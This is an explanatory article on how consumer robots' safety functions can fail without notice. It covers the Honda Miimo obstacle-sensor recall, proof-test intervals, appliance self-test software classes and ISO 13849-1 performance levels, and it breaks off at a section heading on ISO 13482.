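# How a consumer robot's safety layer can fail unnoticed

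## How robots are kept from hurting people, and how that protection can fail unnoticed

A consumer robot, such as a robot vacuum or robot lawn mower, moves around a home or garden and does a chore without anyone steering it. Because these robots work among adults, children and pets, manufacturers build automatic protections into them. For example, a mower's blade stops when somebody lifts the machine, and a vacuum brakes at the top of a staircase. Engineers call an automatic action that prevents one particular injury a safety function. A robot's safety functions together make up its safety layer, which protects people when the ordinary control system would otherwise let the robot hurt them.

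A safety function can stop working while the robot goes on mowing or cleaning as before, so the owner's first sign of trouble may be an injury. Engineers in factories and chemical plants knew about this problem long before robots reached the home. According to the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, undetected failures in protection systems were among the main things that the drafters of an international safety standard set out to prevent in 1993. Their draft became IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and engineers still take much of their vocabulary from it.

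### The robots people have at home

The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, 37% more than the year before (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). It draws its figures from a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true total is probably higher. Most of these robots are mass-market household machines, usually small enough for one person to carry.

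Humanoid robots are still rare. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 cm) sold in 2025, all intended for commercial and professional work. Institutions and companies bought most of them to develop AI models, according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026). A few manufacturers now want to sell them to households too. The robotics company 1X offers early access to its humanoid NEO for $20,000. A California factory is already in production, and the first private deliveries are planned by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. NEO is 165 cm tall and weighs just under 30 kg, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. It can reportedly lift up to 70 kg and carry about 25 kg.

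Unlike a robot vacuum, a machine of that size can hurt someone by gripping too hard or falling over. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that the key safety standards lag behind the technology.

### From sensor to motor in a robot mower

The robot mower is a useful example because it is common and carries a blade. Husqvarna's March 2026 manual for two small Automower models describes a battery-powered machine that cuts on a schedule inside a boundary, which can be a buried or pegged wire or a virtual line. The mower drives back to its station when its charge runs low.

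All of that is ordinary control. Sensors measure the mower's position and battery level, a computer works out where to go next, and motors turn the wheels and the blade disc. This loop repeats while the mower is working.

A safety function has the same three stages. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of engineering lecture slides from a Norwegian university, divides a safety system into detectors, a logic solver (one or more computers) and actuating items such as valves or brakes. Husqvarna's *Tilt Sensor; Lift Sensor; Collision Sensor*, part of an older mower manual, gives a simple example. The mower has a tilt sensor in the rear of its chassis, and the blade motor switches off if someone lifts the back without shutting the mower down first or if the front rises by accident. The mower tries to restart about 20 seconds after it is level again.

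The control system keeps the blade motor turning, and the tilt safety function overrides it to stop the motor. The control system works every minute, but the tilt function matters only on a demand, meaning an occasion that calls for the protection. An example is a child picking up a running mower, and a whole summer may pass without any demand.

A mower's safe state, the condition it should enter on a demand, is standstill with the blade stopped. Reaching it takes time, and Husqvarna tells owners to wait at least three seconds after switching the mower off before they move it. The safety function must therefore act quickly enough. In *Failures and Failure Classification*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an industrial shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. If it takes longer, it has failed, even if it eventually closes. In certain situations, however, Rausand notes that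 a safe state exists only while something keeps controlling the equipment. A walking robot is one example, because it falls when it loses power.

Manufacturers also rely on measures outside the safety layer. STIHL fits its robot mower with a protective strip that makes accidental contact with the blades less likely, and a STOP button that halts both the mower and its blades. Husqvarna tells people to stay three metres away from a working mower and to keep children under eight out of the area. Such rules mean the safety layer has to act less often, but they can't stop the blade if a child ignores them.

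### A robot drives just as well without its protection

The Create 3, a small wheeled robot for teaching and programming, shows how little a robot's task depends on its safety layer. It is made by iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum. iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides* explains how the robot avoids driving off edges, which the company calls cliffs. The cliff sensors are only at the front, so the software lets the robot reverse a short distance only after it has driven forward, on the reasoning that the floor it has just crossed has no drop in it. The software also caps the speed at 0.306 metres per second, because a faster robot may go over the edge before it can stop, even with a perfect sensor. At a deceleration of 0.9 metres per second squared, the robot's default limit for commanded changes of speed, stopping takes about 5 cm from the capped speed and about 12 cm from the robot's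 maximum of 0.460 metres per second.

A programmer can switch off all these protections with a single setting. The robot still drives and obeys commands, and on a flat floor with no stairs, an onlooker would see little difference beyond the higher top speed. The setting also switches off the orange light that warns when the robot is nearing its limit on backward travel. iRobot limited the danger somewhat by making the protections come back temporarily whenever the robot runs one of its built-in autonomous behaviours. iRobot's specification for programmers of the Roomba 500 vacuum describes a similar mode, which shuts off the functions that respond to cliffs, a wheel dropping and charger faults.

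In these two robots, someone knowingly turns the protection off. A fault can also turn off a robot's protection without the owner choosing to.

### Why a broken sensor can go unnoticed

If the mower's wheel motor fails, the mower stops and the grass grows. The owner notices within days, without testing anything, because mowing uses the motor constantly.

A tilt sensor can fail without anyone noticing during normal mowing. On a level lawn, a working sensor reads "level" hour after hour, and so does one stuck in that position. The fault shows only when somebody lifts the mower, and by then the blade is already exposed. Honda recalled a robot mower because its obstacle sensor could stick in much the same way.

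Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish a failure, which is an event at one moment, from a fault, which is the state that follows and may last. The danger here comes from the lasting fault. If a sensor sticks in May and is first needed in August, the household has been unprotected for three months.

Following IEC 61508, Lundteigen and Rausand sort failures of safety systems by their effect and by whether anything reveals them. A safe failure triggers the protection when there is no need for it, or makes such a false alarm more likely. A dangerous failure stops the protection from working on a demand, or makes it less likely to work. Detected failures are those that automatic diagnostics report; the others stay hidden until a test or a demand brings them out. For a mower, the four combinations might look like this:

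| Kind of failure | Example in a robot mower | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, detected | The bumper switch sticks in the pressed position. A self-test finds the fault and the mower stops. | An error message |
| Safe, undetected | The tilt sensor now and then gives a false "tilted" signal, and the blade stops on flat ground. | Odd stops with no explanation |
| Dangerous, detected | The tilt sensor's circuit dies. A self-test finds the fault, and the software keeps the blade off. | An error message and a mower that will not cut |
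| Dangerous, undetected | The tilt sensor sticks at "level". The blade will keep turning when someone lifts the mower. | Nothing |

The last row is the undetected dangerous failure, the kind that hurts people. Which row a fault falls into depends partly on design. Suppose the cable to the tilt sensor breaks. If the software treats a missing signal as "level", the break is dangerous and nobody will know. If it treats a missing signal as "tilted", the blade stops and the break is only a nuisance.

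A mower that stops whenever a signal flickers cuts less grass. According to Rausand, a safety system's two main tasks are to act when it is needed and not to act otherwise. If a designer considers only the first task, the owner may stop using the machine or tamper with it.

### What causes these failures

IEC 61508 divides failures into two types. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation and occur at unpredictable times. Systematic failures come from a mistake in the design, the manufacturing, the instructions or elsewhere, and only correcting that mistake at its source can remove them.

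The first family of faults includes wear, such as a spring weakening, dirt working into a switch, or a sensor's moving part beginning to stick. It also includes random electronic faults, such as a transistor failing in a state that looks normal. These faults affect one mower at a time, and engineers can estimate how often they occur.

A software error can cause a systematic failure, which Lundteigen and Rausand describe as a mistake already present in the product plus a condition that triggers it. The mistake can exist for years without causing a failure, and a product that passes every test under one set of conditions may still fail under another. The failure recurs whenever the triggering condition does. Every unit that runs the same software contains the same mistake, so one error in a popular model is a problem for thousands of homes at once.

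A false assumption can defeat a protection even when each part works as its designer intended. The Create 3 backs up on the assumption that it is still on the floor it has just crossed. iRobot anticipated that someone might lift the robot and put it down elsewhere, so the limit on backward movement applies immediately when that happens. Without that rule, the robot could reverse toward a staircase because it had just crossed safe floor in a different room.

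Sometimes the manufacturer removes a protection, perhaps to save money or because another part seems to do the same job. Rausand's list of causes includes a similar one, omissions from the safety requirements. Self-tests can't detect the removal because the part they would check is gone.

The remaining cause is tampering. An owner tired of false stops may tape down a switch, and a stranger may get into the robot through the network. Husqvarna forbids changes to its mower's design and advises owners to stay off untrusted networks. The company delivers new software to the mower wirelessly. It prints the factory PIN, 1234, in the manual and recommends a strong, unique one.

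Lundteigen and Rausand report that the failure rates manufacturers publish mainly reflect random hardware failures, and that users often experience higher rates. A low published rate for a sensor is therefore weak evidence that failures from software errors or false assumptions are also rare.

### Finding hidden faults, and surviving them

The direct way to find a hidden fault is a proof test. A technician creates the situation that should trigger the protection, under controlled conditions, and checks whether it acts. With yearly tests, a fault that arises at a random time stays hidden for about six months on average.

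Households test some safety features without meaning to. Every time owners press the STOP button on a Husqvarna mower, they also check that it works, and Husqvarna tells them not to use the mower if it doesn't. Normal use doesn't test the tilt sensor in the same way, because Husqvarna instructs owners to switch the mower off before lifting it. If they always do, the sensor may not have to act until a child lifts the mower while it is running.

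Machines can also test themselves. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these automatic tests detect, weighted by how often each kind occurs. If dangerous faults arise ten times in a million hours of operation and the self-tests detect nine of them, coverage is 90%. Faults that only a proof test would find count as undetected.

Rausand describes two techniques for such tests. One checks a circuit against known characteristics, such as its voltage or signal timing. This can catch a broken cable but may miss a sensor that has jammed mechanically, because its circuit may still work normally. The other technique compares two units that should agree. If one tilt sensor reads "level" and its neighbour reads "tilted", the computer can detect a fault even if it cannot tell which sensor is wrong.

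Comparison requires redundancy, meaning two or more channels that can each perform the same safety function. With two tilt sensors, either of which can stop the blade, the mower can have single-fault tolerance, so no single fault removes the protection. *Safe vs Dangerous*, an article on the chip maker Analog Devices' engineering site, notes that IEC 61508 sets requirements for fault tolerance even where the calculated failure rate is already low enough, so that designers do not rely too heavily on hardware reliability alone.

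Redundancy loses much of its value if the first fault stays hidden. A mower with one stuck sensor and one working sensor still protects people, but it now depends on a single sensor without anyone knowing, and the next fault ends the protection. A second channel therefore works best with a test that reports when either channel has failed.

Both channels can also fail from one shared cause, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, water can get into the housing and ruin both sensors, or both channels can run the same faulty program. Lundteigen and Rausand note that a systematic fault copied into several channels will disable all of them under the same conditions. Two identical sensors from one production batch therefore protect well against random wear but poorly against a mistake in their design. According to the guide to machine controls by IFA (2017), the research institute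 of the German accident insurers, engineers grade a safety function's reliability by performance level, which takes into account component quality, diagnostic coverage and measures against common-cause failure.

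## A robot mower whose obstacle sensor could stick: the Honda Miimo recall

Honda introduced its Miimo robot mower in Europe in 2012 and has sold 170,000 worldwide, according to Stuff's *I met the next-gen Honda Miimo robot mowers*, a report from the October 2025 launch of new models. One of the Miimo's safety functions makes it back away when it runs into something. In one generation, the sensor for this function could stick, which led to a recall in the UK.

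### How the Miimo senses a collision

The Miimo's whole outer cover serves as its bumper. It sits loosely on the chassis and can shift in any horizontal direction. When the mower hits a tree, the tree holds the cover back while the chassis rolls on slightly underneath. The mount shaft, a part magnetised by magnets on the cover, then moves across a sensor, which registers the collision. According to Honda's *About Miimo*, the mower can detect a collision from any direction, stop at once, and carry on after going round the obstacle.

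According to Honda's *Product Concept and Specification* (2013), a set of slides about the first Miimo, the sensor responds once the cover has moved at least 10 mm relative to the chassis. The mower then reverses 30 cm and sets off again at a random angle. If the signal lasts 3 seconds, the blade motor stops. After 9 seconds, the wheels stop too and the mower locks until somebody enters its PIN.

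So on that first model, a brief bump did not stop the blade. The function protected people mainly by moving the blade away from them, which it could do only if the mower detected the bump.

The recalled mowers belong to a later generation. When Honda launched them, it advertised new, quieter sensors with a "Joystick" structure. The new design kept the mount shaft, which Honda's *Owner's Manual* (2023) for these models lists, with a mount cap, as part of the obstruction sensor. The redesign may or may not have contributed to the fault.

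### The UK recall

*Honda Miimo Robotic Lawn Mower*, a recall notice from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), reports that repeated contact with obstacles over time could cause the sensor's mount shaft to stick, and the mower could then fail to detect obstacles (PSD 2407-0132). OPSS rated the risk as serious and warned that vulnerable people in the mower's work area could be injured. It also found that the mower did not meet the UK's 2008 machinery safety regulations.

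The notice covers six models, from the HRM1000 to the HRM4000 Live. Their listed serial numbers span about 16,500 machines, though Honda may have sold many of those outside the UK. The notice is undated, but if the first four digits of its number stand for a year and a month, OPSS opened the case in July 2024, about ten months after Honda printed the 2023 manual. The notice doesn't describe a repair or indicate whether anyone was injured. It refers owners to Honda's recall page and customer service line for details.

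OPSS describes the problem as a manufacturing defect, but the sensor sticks only after repeated contact. The fault therefore has features of both systematic and random failures, the two types in IEC 61508. Its origin is systematic, but its timing looks random because how often a mower bumps into things depends on the garden. An identical replacement sensor would have the same defect and could also stick after repeated contact.

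### Why a stuck sensor looks like an empty lawn

What the owner sees depends on where the shaft sticks. If it jams away from its resting position, the sensor keeps reporting a collision. On the first Miimo, this would have stopped the blade after 3 seconds and locked the mower after 9. Other manufacturers' mowers respond similarly. Roborock's *Error Code E21* covers a bumper signal that stays on. The mower stops, and Roborock advises the owner to tap the bumper in case it is stuck. Husqvarna's *Collision sensor problem* lists debris between the body and the chassis as one cause of its error message.

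If the shaft jams in its resting position, the sensor reports "no contact". A working sensor gives the same reading on an empty lawn, where the mower spends nearly all its time. As with a tilt sensor stuck at "level", the software gets no signal to stop the mower, and a self-test of the circuit may miss the jam.

Honda's 2023 manual lists error messages for faults in the lift, tilt and rollover sensors and in the stop switch, but none for an obstruction sensor that has stopped working. Its "Obstruction detection" message appears when the sensor is detecting something. The manual for an older model, the HRM 520, does include a message for an obstruction sensor that is inactive or blocked. It's not clear how the HRM 520 recognised an inactive sensor, or whether it would have detected a shaft stuck in the middle.

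If a Miimo with a stuck obstacle sensor ran into a tree, it would keep pushing against the trunk until its wheels slipped or stalled. An owner who was watching would see that something was wrong. The mower might also report the slip or stall, since the 2023 models have messages for tire slip and for a blocked wheel motor. But for tire slip, Honda tells the owner to measure the tread and replace the tire if 3 mm or less is left. New tires wouldn't fix the sensor, so the mower still wouldn't detect people.

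There are fewer such clues when the boundary wire is carefully installed. Honda asks for 30 to 50 cm between the wire and large objects, which keeps the mower from hitting walls and trees. This reduces wear on the shaft, but it also means a person could be the first solid thing the mower hits in months.

### The lift sensor and the STOP button

The Miimo has other ways to stop its blade, but none of them can replace the obstruction sensor. The lift sensor detects when a metal plate on the cover moves away from it, so it responds when the cover rises. If the mower runs into the leg of a toddler sitting on the grass, the leg pushes the cover sideways. Sometimes the cover may also rise, as it can on a stone, and the lift sensor could then stop the blade, but by then the mower is already climbing onto the child's leg.

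The red STOP button works only if someone sees the danger, can get to the mower and knows what to press. Honda advises approaching from behind, because a person coming from the front or side may accidentally touch the mower or fall over it. A small child in the mower's path can't be expected to do any of this, and the Miimo is meant to work without an adult standing by.

If the sensor fails, the mower, which weighs about 11.5 kg, may keep pushing against a person while its blades turn at up to 2,500 revolutions a minute. Only the shape of the cover, whose edge is some distance from the blades, then keeps a hand or foot away from them. Honda deliberately made the blades hard to reach, so the next collision will not necessarily cut someone.

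### How long a silent fault lasts

The harm a silent fault can do depends on how often it arises and how long it stays hidden. Neither Honda's manual nor the OPSS notice gives a failure rate, so the following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose the sensor fails at a constant rate L of 0.02 per year, which means that about 2% of working sensors stick each year. Suppose also that nobody tests the sensor during the mower's ten-year life. The chance that it still works after t years is e^(−Lt), so the chance that it is dead is 1 − e^(−Lt). This starts at zero and reaches about 18% by the end of the tenth year. Averaging it over the whole time T between tests gives the share of time for which the sensor is dead:

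1 − (1 − e^(−LT)) / (LT)

Here LT is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the result is 9.4%. Of 1,000 such mowers with ages spread evenly from zero to ten years, about 94 would have no collision protection at any moment. If the times when children step in front of mowers are unrelated to the state of the sensor, 9.4% is also the chance that the sensor is not working when a child needs it.

When LT is small, the formula is very close to LT/2, because a fault stays hidden for half the test interval on average. With a weekly test, T is 1/52 of a year, and the sensor is dead about 0.02% of the time.

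| Time between tests | Share of time the sensor is dead | Average dead time in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years (no test) | 9.4% | About 11 months |
| One year | 1.0% | About 5 weeks |
| One week | 0.02% | About 17 hours |

The sensor is equally prone to sticking in all three rows, but testing it weekly makes it almost 500 times less likely to be out of action when it is needed. Engineers therefore treat the interval between proof tests as part of a safety function's design and don't leave it to the user.

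The figures depend on some generous assumptions, including that the owner parks the mower from the moment a test fails until it is repaired, and that the test finds every fault. Suppose the weekly test misses one fault in ten, perhaps because it pushes the cover from the front and the shaft sticks only when pushed from the side. Those missed faults arise at a rate of 0.002 per year and stay hidden for up to ten years, so they alone keep the sensor dead about 1% of the time. A quick weekly test that misses them is then no better than a thorough test once a year.

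The constant rate is also a simplification. The Miimo's shaft sticks after repeated contact, so it is presumably more likely to fail in its fifth season than in its first. Tests therefore matter most on old mowers, whose owners may have stopped paying for an annual service.

### A fault that one test would have found: the LawnBott

An earlier recall involved the LawnBott, an Italian-made robot mower that lacked protection in a different way. According to CPSC (2008), its blades kept turning when someone lifted it, and a gap at the side could let a foot past the shield and into the blade. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced the recall of about 530 mowers on April 25, 2008. Kyodo America, which imported the mowers into the United States and sold them for between $1,750 and $2,750, knew of one customer who had suffered minor cuts when lifting the mower. The remedy was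 a repair.

CPSC doesn't explain why the blades kept turning, but its notice describes the problem as a property of the recalled models, not as something that developed with use. If so, the formula above doesn't apply, because the protection was missing from the day of purchase. A factory test that lifted one running mower, with suitable precautions, could have found the problem before the first sale. Dealers sold the LawnBott for two years, and the one reported injury happened when a customer lifted a running mower.

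A factory test would not have caught the Miimo's fault, because a new shaft moves freely. The mower could lose its collision protection after a few hundred bumps, so only a test repeated during its life can find the fault.

The two mowers also differ in what protected people after the safety function failed. The LawnBott models whose blades kept turning also had a gap in their shield, while OPSS reports no such problem with the Miimo's cover.

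### Tests by dealers and owners

Honda expected the shaft to wear. The maintenance schedule in the 2023 manual calls for a dealer to measure the mount cap and mount shaft, and replace them if necessary, every year or every 840 hours of cutting, whichever comes first. Honda's advice on blades uses the examples of a mower that works 11.4 hours a day, which would reach 840 hours in about ten weeks, and one that works 2.6 hours a day, which would take almost eleven months. If the first mower ran all year and was serviced annually, it would work almost five times the 840-hour limit between services.

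Measuring the shaft can reveal wear before it sticks, but it doesn't test whether the sensor responds when something pushes the cover. A shaft of the right size might still jam for another reason, such as dirt. A proof test would push the cover from several sides and check for a signal each time. Dealers have had equipment for a similar test since the first Miimo. Honda's slides show that model's service menu displaying the state of the lift sensors while the dealer raises the cover.

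The manual gives owners a proof test for the STOP button, in which they start the mower on a test run, press the button and check that the mower stops. It gives no proof test for the obstruction sensor, although one would be easy to devise. An owner could, for example, stand a heavy box in the mower's path and watch from a distance to see if it turns back. The HRM 520 manual does tell owners to move the cover fully and check that the sensors respond, but only as the remedy for an error message, so an owner whose mower shows no message has no reason to look it up.

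Service staff for Navimow, another brand of robot mower, use an app to test the machine's parts. ISEKI France's *Tondeuse Robot Notice d’Utilisation* (2025) lists the bumper assembly among the parts tested. Only trained people may use the app, and they must remove the blades first. These restrictions are sensible, but they mean the bumper is tested when a mower comes in for service rather than every week on the lawn.

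### Tests the mower could run by itself

People will sometimes fail to run a test that depends on them. It seems possible for the Miimo to run two checks by itself, mostly with equipment it already has.

The docking station could test the sensor. The mower drives into it whenever the battery runs low, and a padded stop there could push the cover back the 10 mm needed to trigger the sensor. The software would then check for a collision signal and, if it found none, keep the blade off and show an error. With one docking a day and the invented failure rate used earlier, the sensor would not be working about 0.003% of the time.

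The stop would push the cover from only one direction, so it could miss a shaft that sticks in another. At two dockings a day, it would also add several hundred contacts in a season, and according to OPSS, repeated contact is what makes the Miimo's shaft stick. A designer could limit this wear by running the test on only one docking in ten, which would still test the sensor about every five days.

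The other check compares two signals that should agree. When a mower pushes against a tree, its wheel motors should draw more current or its wheels should slip, and its cover should shift at the same time. If the wheels are straining and the collision sensor still reports "no contact", something is wrong. The Miimo already collects related data. According to Honda, it measures the current to its blade motor and slows down in thick grass. The 2023 models can also report tire slip and a blocked wheel motor. The comparison would add a rule that treats these signs, when there is no bump signal, as a possible sensor fault and not only as a worn tire.

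Wheels also strain on slopes and slip on wet grass, so a rule that is too sensitive will stop the mower unnecessarily, but loosening it too much will let real faults go undetected. Requiring several such events on level ground before the mower stops would reduce false alarms but leave the fault in place a little longer.

The comparison can reveal the fault when the mower hits a tree, before it hits a child. It works poorly in a garden with nothing solid to hit, though the docking test would still work there. The mower would still need its collision sensor, because a child's leg may give way before the wheels strain enough to trigger the rule.

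Neither check appears in Honda's 2023 manual. The Roborock and Husqvarna error messages respond to a bumper signal that is on, which is the easier case. Navimow's bumper test is for service workshops. Some manufacturer may compare motor load with the bump signal without advertising it, since companies rarely publish their mowers' internal diagnostics.

### Ultrasonic sensors as a second means of detection

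Some newer Miimos have a second way to detect obstacles. Stuff reported that three of the four models Honda presented in October 2025 have an ultrasonic sensor adapted from the parking sensors in Honda's cars. The sensor emits sound too high for people to hear and measures the echo, so the mower can detect an object before touching it. The fourth model, the 1500i, relies on its bump sensor alone.

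An ultrasonic sensor would guard against the fault in the recall better than a second bump sensor of the same design. Two identical shafts under one cover would take the same impacts and could stick in the same season. An ultrasonic sensor has no shaft and doesn't depend on the cover moving, so the wear that disables the bump sensor wouldn't affect it. The two sensors still share a battery and probably a computer, and a failure in either of those could affect both.

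The ultrasonic and bump sensors are redundant only if each can keep the blade away from a person without the other, and Honda's publicity doesn't give enough detail to tell whether they can. Honda's *New Wireless Models* presents the ultrasonic sensor as obstacle avoidance, alongside "360° safety sensors", which suggests that its main purpose may be to steer round things. Ultrasonic sensors can also miss people, because soft clothing reflects sound weakly and a forward-facing sensor can't detect a foot at the mower's side. In those situations the mower still depends on its bump sensor.

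The two sensors could also check each other. If the new ultrasonic sensor detects an object getting closer until it is almost touching the mower, and no bump registers, the software could flag a possible fault in the bump sensor. A mower that steers round most obstacles seldom bumps into anything, so its shaft wears more slowly, but without such a check, a shaft that does stick could go unnoticed for longer.

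## The self-tests and fault tolerance that standards demand of home machines

How much a home robot has to test itself depends largely on which safety standard its manufacturer follows. For robot vacuums and mowers, this is usually the household appliance standard IEC 60335-1, along with supplementary standards for particular machines. Robots that fetch things for people or support their movements fall under ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. Both rely on more general standards for the control electronics.

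Safety standards are voluntary, as Jacobs notes in *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, a set of slides from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for manufacturing engineering. But in the EU, if a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, its product is presumed to comply with the law, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise.

### Software classes in household appliances

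IEC 60730-1 covers automatic controls in household appliances, and its Annex H sorts their software into three classes. According to Microchip's *Software Classes*, a chip maker's guide, nobody relies on class A software for safety. A mower's timetable would be an example. Class B software includes code that guards against hazards when part of the appliance fails, but not when the software itself is at fault. Class C software must prevent hazards without other protective devices. For example, the software that switches off a heater would be class B if a thermal fuse could also cut the power, and class C if nothing else could. IEC 60335-1 has its own software annex, whose two lists of faults correspond closely to classes B and C.

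Most household appliances need only class B, according to Microchip. The definition of class B leaves out software faults, so its self-tests check for broken hardware, not mistakes in the program. Manufacturers deal with programming mistakes mainly through careful development and paperwork. Microchip's *Class B Requirements* lists the documents needed for certification, which cover the program sequence, control and data flow, timing, a fault tree and the general design philosophy.

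### How a processor tests itself

The most common design is a single processor that tests itself periodically, according to *PSoC 6 IEC 60730 Class B safety software library for ModusToolbox*, the documentation for a set of ready-made tests.

The processor's registers hold the numbers it is working on, and a bit in a register can get stuck at 0 or 1. If a mower's tilt sensor reports 40 degrees, which is 101000 in binary, and the bit worth 32 is stuck at 0, the processor works with 001000, or 8 degrees, and leaves the blade on. The test program checks for such faults by writing 01010101 into the register, reading it back, and doing the same with 10101010. Each bit has to hold both a 0 and a 1, so a stuck bit makes one of the two readings wrong.

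The program counter is the register that holds the address of the next instruction. If it fails, the processor may jump past the code that reads the bumper. A test can call short routines at widely separated addresses and check that each returns its own number. STMicroelectronics' *AN4435 Application note* also includes a control flow check in its start-up tests. Typically, each block of the program adds a fixed value to a running total, and a wrong total at the end means the processor skipped a block or ran one twice.

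Class B tests also cover interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current task for something urgent, such as a pressed bumper. The software can count them over a fixed period to check whether they have stopped or are coming too often.

Electronic Design describes checking the main clock against an independent reference, preferably an external crystal. A counter measures the main clock's speed over a fixed interval set by the reference. A slow clock delays every timed protection. On the first Miimo, a collision signal had to last 3 seconds before the blade motor stopped, and with the clock at half speed that would have taken 6 seconds.

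Program memory and working memory need different tests. The program should never change, so the manufacturer stores a checksum, a number calculated from the program's entire contents, and the robot recalculates it to check that it still matches. This method has to catch any single wrong bit. Working memory changes all the time, so a stored checksum can't verify it. Instead, the robot writes patterns into the memory cells and reads them back, working through the addresses in both directions to expose cells that disturb their neighbours.

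Inputs are the hardest part to test because the processor usually has nothing to compare a reading with. Designers often check whether the reading is plausible. A garden thermometer that reports minus 200 degrees, for example, has presumably come loose. But a tilt sensor stuck at "level" or a bumper stuck at "no contact" passes this check, because both readings are plausible.

### How a watchdog works

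A frozen processor can't run any of these tests, so designers add a watchdog, a separate timer that counts down from, say, 100 milliseconds. Working software restarts the count on each pass through its main loop. If the program hangs, the count reaches zero and the watchdog resets the processor. The motors must switch off by default during the reset, or the robot will keep moving while its computer restarts.

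A basic watchdog reacts only when the software's signal is late. A windowed watchdog also resets the processor when the signal comes too early, which can catch a program stuck in a short loop that includes the signal. The watchdog should also have its own clock, because if it shares the processor's clock and that clock stops, the countdown stops too.

A watchdog confirms only that the code that restarts its countdown is still running. If a timer interrupt restarts the countdown, the task that reads the bumper could stop without the watchdog reaching zero. An expert witness alleged this weakness in Toyota's electronic throttle. A better design has each important task set a flag when it finishes, and restarts the countdown only when all the flags are set.

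### What class C adds

Class C adds a test of whether the processor decodes and carries out instructions correctly, according to a list of requirements from Renesas, another chip maker. This test could catch a processor that adds two numbers wrongly even though its registers are sound. The tests of the registers and program counter must also cover "DC faults", which include stuck bits and short circuits between neighbouring signal lines.

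A design can meet class C with two processors that compare their results, or with a single processor that has both periodic self-tests and separate monitoring. Two processors are better at catching a fault that appears between tests, because they can compare results continuously. But if both read the same stuck bumper switch, they will get the same false reading that nobody is there, and the comparison won't detect the fault.

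### Performance levels in ISO 13849-1

The appliance rules specify which electronic parts to test. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machinery of all kinds, grades a whole safety function, from the sensor to the part that stops the motor. The designer first works out which performance level the function needs. Jacobs describes a decision tree with three questions: how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury would be permanent, exposure is rare and escape is hardly possible, the required level is d.

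Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The right-hand column of the table converts this into the average number of failures a year among 1,000 robots that are always switched on.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year per 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 88 to 876 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 26 to 88 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 to 26 |
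| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 to 9 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 to 0.9 |

The invented failure rate used earlier for the Miimo's sensor, 2% a year, equals 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and falls within level c, but without tests that sensor was dead for 9.4% of a ten-year life. The level is based on how often protection fails, not on how long it stays broken. This makes sense for a factory gate that workers open every hour, because they soon notice a fault. The level is much less informative for a sensor that a household may need once in five years.

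Four things determine the level a design can reach. The first is its category, which describes its structure, such as whether it has one channel or two. The second is component life, expressed as each channel's mean time to dangerous failure, with 3 to 10 years counted as low, 10 to 30 as medium and 30 to 100 as high. The third is diagnostic coverage, which is low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%, with anything under 60% counted as none. The fourth is protection against common-cause failure, which categories 2, 3 and 4 require. The designer earns points for steps such as separating the cables or using two different technologies, and needs at least 65 out of 100.

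Good components alone cannot raise a single channel above level c. The standard lets a designer claim a mean time to failure of at most 100 years for one channel, however good its parts are. A year has 8,760 hours, so the lowest failure rate the designer can claim is 1 / (100 × 8,760), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls in level c. To reach level d or e, the designer has to add tests or a second channel.

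With two such channels, the main risk is a shared cause that disables both. Suppose diagnostics detect nearly all single faults in time, but 2% of each channel's dangerous failures also disable the other channel. Both channels then fail together at a rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within level e. If the share is 10%, the rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the design drops to level d even though its components are just as reliable.

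### One stop function in five designs

A household robot may have a bumper that should stop the wheels when it touches a person. If the transistor that switches current to the wheel motors fails in the "on" state, the current keeps flowing whatever the controller commands. What happens next depends on the category. The last column gives the highest level each category reaches in the standard's simplified method.

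| Category | Design of the stop function | After the transistor fails | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One switch, one controller, one transistor | The robot does not stop, and nothing reports the fault | b |
| 1 | The same, with well-tried components | The same, but the fault is less likely | c |
| 2 | One channel plus equipment that tests it | The robot does not stop until a test finds the fault | d |
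| 3 | Two complete channels | The second channel stops the robot | d |
| 4 | Two channels with very thorough fault detection | The second channel stops the robot, and the fault comes to light by the next demand | e |

Only designs in categories 3 and 4 keep the safety function working after the fault. In category 2, the robot might briefly switch off its motor current each time it leaves the dock and check that the current falls. If it doesn't, the test equipment needs another way to cut the power, such as a main relay, because the failed transistor can't.

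The simplified method assumes that category 2 tests run at least 100 times as often as demands occur. A new fault then stays hidden for half a test interval on average, so a demand comes before the next test in about one case in 200. This protects people well if the test finds every fault and they bump into the robot no more often than the designer expected.

ISO 13849-1 requires category 3 systems to detect a single fault only where reasonably practicable, so Jacobs's slides overstate the requirement when they describe detection as certain. One transistor in a category 3 robot could therefore fail unnoticed, and the other could fail later. Category 4 guards against such a build-up of undetected faults.

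Industrial robots have had to meet stricter requirements for years. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) describes the requirement in ISO 10218-1 as level d with category 3, or an equivalent design in which no single fault removes the safety function. A class B appliance with one self-testing processor is closer to category 2. Part of the difference is that factory arms are usually much stronger than a robot vacuum, but this applies less to a home robot that can lift a heavy load.

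### What ISO 13482 asks of personal care robots

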